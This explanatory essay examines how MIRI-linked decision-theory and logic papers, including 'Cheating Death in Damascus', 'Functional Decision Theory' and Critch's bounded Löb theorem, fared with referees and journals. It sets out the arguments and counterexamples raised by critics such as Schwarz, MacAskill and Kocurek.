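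The case against CDT adapts an old story about a man who flees from Death. Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for them tomorrow. The agent can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. They value their life at $1,000, and Death has already predicted perfectly where they will be. If the agent is 90 per cent sure of staying, they think Death is probably in Damascus, so CDT values staying at $100 and fleeing at $899. But as the agent leans towards fleeing, Death becomes more likely to be in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better.

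James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, has the agent keep revising these beliefs until the two options are equally attractive, which happens at a 50.05 per cent chance of staying. The agent may then do either, although fleeing wastes $1 and Death wins regardless. An agent following FDT stays in Damascus because it recognises that a different choice would have meant a different prediction.

Much of *Cheating Death in Damascus* discusses other philosophers' work. It sets out Joyce's procedure step by step, explains how a rival version differs, and credits earlier philosophers with ideas related to FDT. It says that a full version of the theory needs an account of counterpossibles and of when two algorithms are similar. It leaves both to future work and argues that FDT's verdicts are clear in the cases discussed.

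The citations for the origins of FDT are also blacked out in the journal version that MIRI posted, presumably for anonymous refereeing. The referees may therefore not have known that MIRI was involved, although they would have found out by searching for the title.

### Why a referee sent "Functional Decision Theory" back

Yudkowsky and Soares released "Functional Decision Theory" as a preprint in October 2017. It offers a longer and more complete case for the theory, with no academic philosopher as co-author. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed it for a journal he does not name. In his 2018 post *On Functional Decision Theory*, he says he recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been revised once and still had serious problems. Schwarz still cited it as a preprint in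 a post that readers were discussing in April 2023.

Schwarz thinks FDT is wrong, but he says that is not why he withheld his approval, since published papers rarely convince him either. He agreed that the paper made a significant point, but he thought it fell short in clarity, coherence of argument and treatment of earlier work.

- The paper mixes up two questions, what would happen if the agent took one box and what would happen if FDT recommended taking one box. Suppose the agent can see that the box is empty. In ordinary English, an agent who took it would get nothing, yet the paper sometimes argues as if the agent would get a million.
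- It hardly explains how to reason from an impossible supposition. In mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so if FDT "had" a different output, the box would contain a million, nothing and a round square.
- It claims that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives a rule for decisions from simpler requirements on preferences, carries over to FDT. Schwarz doubted this, because the theorem requires probabilities to stay coherent under a supposition, and an impossible supposition probably makes them incoherent.
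- It repeatedly asserts that FDT "outperforms" its rivals without a measure of performance that their defenders would accept.
- It criticises CDT and EDT at length, often unoriginally or mistakenly, and leaves out similar proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier.

The preprint does cite Gauthier, but not the work Schwarz had in mind. A passage that Schwarz quotes is also worded slightly differently in the preprint, so he probably refereed another version.

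Authors can repair most of these faults, and Schwarz thought a few more rounds of major revision could probably have made the paper publishable. The hardest to repair is the lack of a theory of counterpossibles, but *The Journal of Philosophy* accepted "Cheating Death", which has the same gap.

Schwarz blamed the paper's presentation for its rejection. He also denied that the journal had rejected it because its authors were outsiders or had ignored obscure academic conventions. As the referee, he is hardly neutral, but he could simply have advised rejection and did not, which supports his account. The authors' interest in AI does not explain the rejection either, since none of the complaints he published concerns it.

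A single rejection is weak evidence of prejudice. Schwarz put the acceptance rate of highly ranked philosophy journals at under 5 per cent. If every submission had an independent 5 per cent chance of acceptance, an author who tried ten journals would have a 60 per cent chance of being rejected by all of them. A good paper has better odds, but its author still has to expect rejections and keep submitting.

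### Blackmail and the measure of success

Schwarz's doubts about the theory itself centre on blackmail. He thinks someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should obviously pay. Under FDT, they should refuse, because people known to refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that could matter to someone already facing the demand.

In *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, a LessWrong discussion of Schwarz's post, one defender answered that the example is impossible because a blackmailer who predicts correctly never approaches a person who would refuse. Other readers pointed out that Schwarz had assumed a reliable but fallible predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares also allow for a fallible predictor. In their example, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1,000,000 of damage. She never approaches anyone she expects to refuse, but she wrongly expects nine in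 every 10,000 refusers to pay.

Suppose 10,000 people would pay a blackmailer and 10,000 would refuse. All the payers receive demands and lose $1,000 each, while nine of the refusers receive demands and lose $1 million each. The average loss is $1,000 for a payer and $900 for a refuser, so refusing is the better policy. Yet each of those nine people would have been $999,000 better off paying. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a theory by how its followers do overall, while Schwarz judges it by how good its choice is for a person in a given situation. Even by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, refusing is the worse policy if the blackmailer mistakenly approaches more than one refuser in 1,000.

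Schwarz conceded in his comments that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average, but he didn't think this was the right test of a theory. He would rather build an agent that follows CDT and cares about more than money. If that agent had enough pride to prefer ruin to submission, it would refuse to pay while still following CDT, so it would not need a new theory.

The LessWrong user dxu defended FDT differently, arguing that someone who seems to be facing blackmail might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction. Refusing can then keep the real person from ever receiving a demand. Another commenter replied that CDT might also recommend refusing in that case, since a simulated person's choice would cause the real blackmailer to hold back. The commenter added that the paper never makes this argument, so it was premature to blame its failure on philosophers' inability to question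 their assumptions. The reply is fair and agrees with Schwarz's diagnosis. Readers who already accepted the theory were giving reasons that a referee could not find in the paper.

### Publication without agreement

A leading journal accepted "Cheating Death" in 2019, but this did not persuade the field. That year William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, wrote in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many people in the community around LessWrong took FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists did not and had said little about it in public. He had read "Functional Decision Theory" and a revised version of "Cheating Death".

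In his best-known counterexample, an agent can take the left box for free or pay $100 to take the right one. A predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, has put a bomb in the left box if she expected the agent to choose the right box. She has left a note to tell the agent that the bomb is there. FDT still recommends the left box, even though this agent will burn to death, because agents who would take it almost never find a bomb there and so save $100.

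MacAskill also questioned whether FDT gives definite advice. A predictor might do fairly well just by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. She would not be modelling anyone's reasoning, so FDT would apparently take both boxes, contrary to the intuition that motivates it. The comparison with calculators is also unclear. Suppose a foreign calculator puts a minus sign in front of every answer that an ordinary one gives without it. It may be calculating something different, or its makers may use the sign to mean "positive". MacAskill thinks no further fact settles whether the two machines run the same algorithm. He called FDT a "promissory note" because it lacked a theory of such matters.

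At least one academic has since tried to supply part of what was missing. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, a paper in the proceedings of the 24th Amsterdam Colloquium, Kocurek rejects FDT in favour of CDT but argues that the problem of impossible suppositions can be solved. He points out that if there are two boxes on a table, supposing that the number of boxes is odd could mean supposing that someone had removed one, which is possible, or that two is an odd number, which is impossible. Likewise, an agent can suppose that whatever algorithm it runs recommends taking only one box, which is possible because it might have run a different algorithm. Schwarz had asked why the FDT paper did not use a supposition of this kind.

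The harder version arises only for an agent that is certain which function it runs. Few people are, but an AI system that can read its own code might be, and Kocurek notes that FDT's inventors first designed it for artificial agents. For such agents, he suggests reinterpreting the agent's mathematical language instead of imagining an impossible world. He does not claim to have a complete theory, but his work is the kind of outside contribution Muehlhauser had hoped papers would attract, and it cites both the accepted paper and the preprint.

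### Programs that read each other's code

Andrew Critch's paper on Löb's theorem was a different case, because a referee in logic can check a proof without agreeing with the author about what matters. Critch, a mathematician with a doctorate from Berkeley, wrote it alone, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published it about three years after its release.

Under Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if p has a proof, then p is true" can also prove p. Real programs cannot search through proofs of every length, so Critch proved a version that limits proof length. It applies to a family of claims p(k), one for each number k. If the system can prove, for all large k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k characters, then the system can prove p(k) for all large k. His theorem also covers other limits that grow fast enough with k.

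Critch applied this to the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In his version, each player is a program that can read the other's code. It searches all proofs of up to k characters for one showing that its opponent will cooperate. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects.

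When such a program meets an exact copy, the two cooperate for large k, though each seems to be waiting for the other and one might expect both to run out of proofs and defect. Let p(k) be the claim that they cooperate. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes p(k) true. The system can prove this implication from the code alone, so Critch's theorem applies and p(k) is provable for large k. The proof is also short enough for the programs to find.

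The program is hard to exploit. If its opponent always defects, it finds no proof that the opponent will cooperate (assuming the proof system proves only true statements), so it defects too. Critch's result also covers programs that aren't identical, as long as each searches far enough for a suitable proof and cooperates if it finds one. His title puts the generalisation of Löb's theorem before the application to games, which suited a logic journal.

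### Bounded reasoners in learning theory

Researchers have also published successors to MIRI's work on reasoning with limited computing power. "A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" is by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, a prominent computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon. It appeared in 2023 at Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge (TARK), the conference that had accepted the short version of logical induction, and the preprint came out at about the same time.

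The paper extends logical induction from beliefs to choices. An agent faces a long series of decisions and cannot calculate what each option is worth. It considers competing simple rules, each of which recommends an option with a predicted reward. If a rule's predictions keep exceeding what the agent expects to get by itself, the agent must keep testing the rule, and can dismiss it only if the rewards fall short of the predictions. The agent's own expectations must not stay too high in the long run. The paper presents this as a theory of rational choice for agents that don't know all the logical consequences of their beliefs, a familiar problem at that conference.

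Vanessa Kosoy's draft "Optimal Predictors" had divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016. She and Alexander Appel developed it into "Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators", which MIRI lists as forthcoming in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. The paper is about when an efficient program's guesses about a hard computation are as good as any efficient program could make them.

Appel and Kosoy's "Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making" appeared in 2025 at the Conference on Learning Theory, a leading venue for the mathematics of machine learning. Many results in that field assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world exactly, which is implausible for an agent much smaller than its world. Appel and Kosoy let each hypothesis specify a set of possible probabilities and assume nothing about how the environment behaves within that set. They prove limits on how much reward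 the learner loses while it learns. The same difficulty arises in embedded agency, but a referee could assess these bounds without knowing about that topic.

| Paper | First public | Outcome | Established academic among the authors | Presented as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cheating Death in Damascus" | March 2017 | *Journal of Philosophy*, May 2020 | Levinstein | Counterexamples to two theories, and a remedy |
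| "Functional Decision Theory" | October 2017 | Rejected by a philosophy journal; still a preprint | None | A full case for a new theory |
| Critch's version of Löb's theorem | February 2016 | *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019 | None | A theorem in logic, applied to games |
| "Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators" | August 2016 | *Journal of Applied Logics*, forthcoming | None | Computational complexity |
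| "A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" | July 2023 | TARK, 2023 | Conitzer | Rational choice with limited computing power |
| "Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making" | April 2025 | Conference on Learning Theory, 2025 | None | Learning theory |

The mathematical papers evidently did not need an established co-author. Levinstein's contribution to "Cheating Death" is harder to assess, because that paper differs from the rejected one in several ways. He brought standing, but he also knew which objections a philosopher would raise. That knowledge probably helped more, since the refereeing was anonymous. Luck may also have mattered, because the two papers may have gone to referees with different tastes.

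These cases can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate, because authors announce acceptances but seldom mention rejections, and some of the papers in the table may have been rejected elsewhere first. Schwarz doesn't normally publish his referee reports and made an exception because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known. Authors also tend to submit work they expect to be accepted. They send a clearly stated theorem to a journal but may leave a series of posts about a confusing question on the forum, so the work that would have been hardest to publish was seldom submitted.
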